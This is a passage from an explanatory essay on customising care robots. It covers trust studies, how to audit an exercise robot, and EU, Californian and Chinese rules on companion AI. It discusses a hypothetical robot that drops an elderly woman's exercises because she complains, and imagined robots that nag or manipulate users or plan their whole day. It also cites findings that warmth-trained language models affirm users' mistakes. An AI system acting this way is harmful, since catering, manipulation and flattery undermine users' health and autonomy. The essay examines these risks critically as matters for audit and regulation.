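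*Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots* (Ahmed, Giuliani and colleagues, 2024) reports a better test, because the robot's advice was useless. Sixty-two people played a game in which they inflated a virtual balloon for points and lost them if it burst. Everyone first customised a small humanoid robot, which then appeared to lose its connection. Half got their own robot back, and the others got a replacement with default settings. The researchers told participants that the robot would learn their style of play and advise them accordingly, but it told them at random to inflate the balloon or to collect their points.

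Following the customised robot's advice more often would therefore have been over-trust, but Ahmed and colleagues found no sign of this. The two groups followed the advice about equally often, took similar risks and rated the robot equally trustworthy. People with the customised robot felt more ownership of it and took longer to decide when it advised them to collect. With 31 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. The customisation was also cosmetic, which is quite different from correcting what a robot has learned.

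More troublingly, people in both groups inflated the balloon further after the robot told them to, although its advice was random. They may have trusted it because they thought it had learned from them, but the study had no group without that belief.

*I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) speculates that people may take customisation as a sign of reliability. It also cites Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more likely to affirm a user's mistakes. An owner who picks a warmer robot might therefore get worse advice and trust it more.

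Controls can also lower people's opinion of a robot for reasons unrelated to its quality. In a 2016 study by Yuan Sun and S. Shyam Sundar, reported by I-Connect007, people who had too much difficulty assembling or programming a robot rated it lower. A tiring settings menu could have the same effect.

### What an audit should measure

The exercise robot would pass an audit of engagement because complaints have stopped, the woman spends longer with it, and it predicts her reactions well. Andriella and colleagues argue that the usual measures may themselves be the problem when it comes to manipulation, because a system that maximises engagement or acceptance is maximising the means by which manipulation works. An auditor therefore has to compare the robot's influence with the user's own goals.

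Measuring one more thing isn't enough either, as three imaginary robots show.

| What the robot does | Time spent with it | Physical skill | Autonomy | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops exercise because she complains | Rises | Falls | Falls later, as she gets weaker | Rises at first |
| Nags her every day until she gives in | Rises | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Plans her whole day for her | Rises | Holds steady | Falls | Rises |

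Testing the user's skills gives the earliest warning that a robot has dropped exercise, but a robot that nags her would score well on the same test. A wellbeing questionnaire would detect the nagging, but not a robot that plans her day for her. To detect that, the auditor has to check which decisions she still makes and whether she could manage them alone.

Before the robot arrives, the auditor should measure how many times the user can stand up from a chair in 30 seconds and record whether she arranges her own outings, then repeat both checks with the robot switched off. Someone other than the robot should ask about her wellbeing, since she may give it polite answers. She may also weaken with age whatever the robot does, so the audit needs to compare her with similar people who don't have a robot.

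Audits can also help establish who was responsible for harm. If the woman falls in the autumn, the cause might be the company's choice of reward, the clinic's failure to check the model, or a relative's edit. Andriella and colleagues propose dividing responsibilities in advance among developers, clinicians and carers, and keeping logs of what the robot did. Those logs conflict with her right to delete, because she may have erased the record that explains why the exercises stopped. A company could keep a short log of changes in the robot's behaviour without the conversations that led to them.

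### What the law requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that do this by exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. The Act covers AI built into products, including physical robots. The ban applies to a technique's effect as well as its objective, so a company probably could not defend a robot's sad voice by saying nobody programmed it. The exercise robot is unlikely to break this rule, because it gave in to the woman's complaints without deceiving her.

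EU data protection law applies more directly to the user model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates things like a person's health, preferences or behaviour, which is what a user model does. The woman can ask the company for her data, have errors corrected and often have the data erased. She can always refuse profiling for direct marketing. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, though dropping a suggestion probably doesn't have such effects.

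These rules apply to robots as well as websites, but it is less clear whom a user should ask if a robot keeps all its data on board and its maker never sees them. Regulators do act against companion software. Italy's data protection authority fined the companion app Replika €5 million, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines them as AI systems that converse in natural language, respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated contact. The definition doesn't require a screen, so it appears to cover a talking robot such as ElliQ, but not a robotic seal that only makes noises. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for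 users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. These requirements wouldn't help the woman see or correct what her robot has learned about her. Just Security criticises American state laws for concentrating on children and suicide prevention, and argues for treating emotional dependency as a risk at every age.

China has gone further with its rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Companies must not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependency, or emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. Users must be able to copy and delete their interaction data, and companies generally need separate consent to train models on sensitive information in it.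 When a user asks to leave, for instance by voice, the service must stop without prolonging the conversation.

The ban on excessive catering fits the exercise case more closely than anything in the European or Californian rules, but a regulator would still have to decide whether giving in to an old woman's complaints is excessive. The right to delete interaction data also doesn't clearly cover conclusions the robot has drawn from it.

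Whether the Chinese rules apply to a physical robot depends partly on what counts as a service. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft covered "products or services", while the final text covers only services. A talking robot whose maker runs the conversation online probably counts as a service. A robot that only purrs is probably exempt, because it doesn't imitate a human personality. Lawyers at Han Kun, discussing companion toys and care robots, warn that one product can fall under several sets of rules at once.

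Some of the rules don't fit robots well. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes mandatory reminders after more than two hours of continuous use, but a robot in someone's living room is arguably in use all day. The fines are also small. The maximum for a serious violation is 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if it harms someone's life or health, while a single UBTECH U1 robot sells for at least 119,800. Authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would cost it far more.
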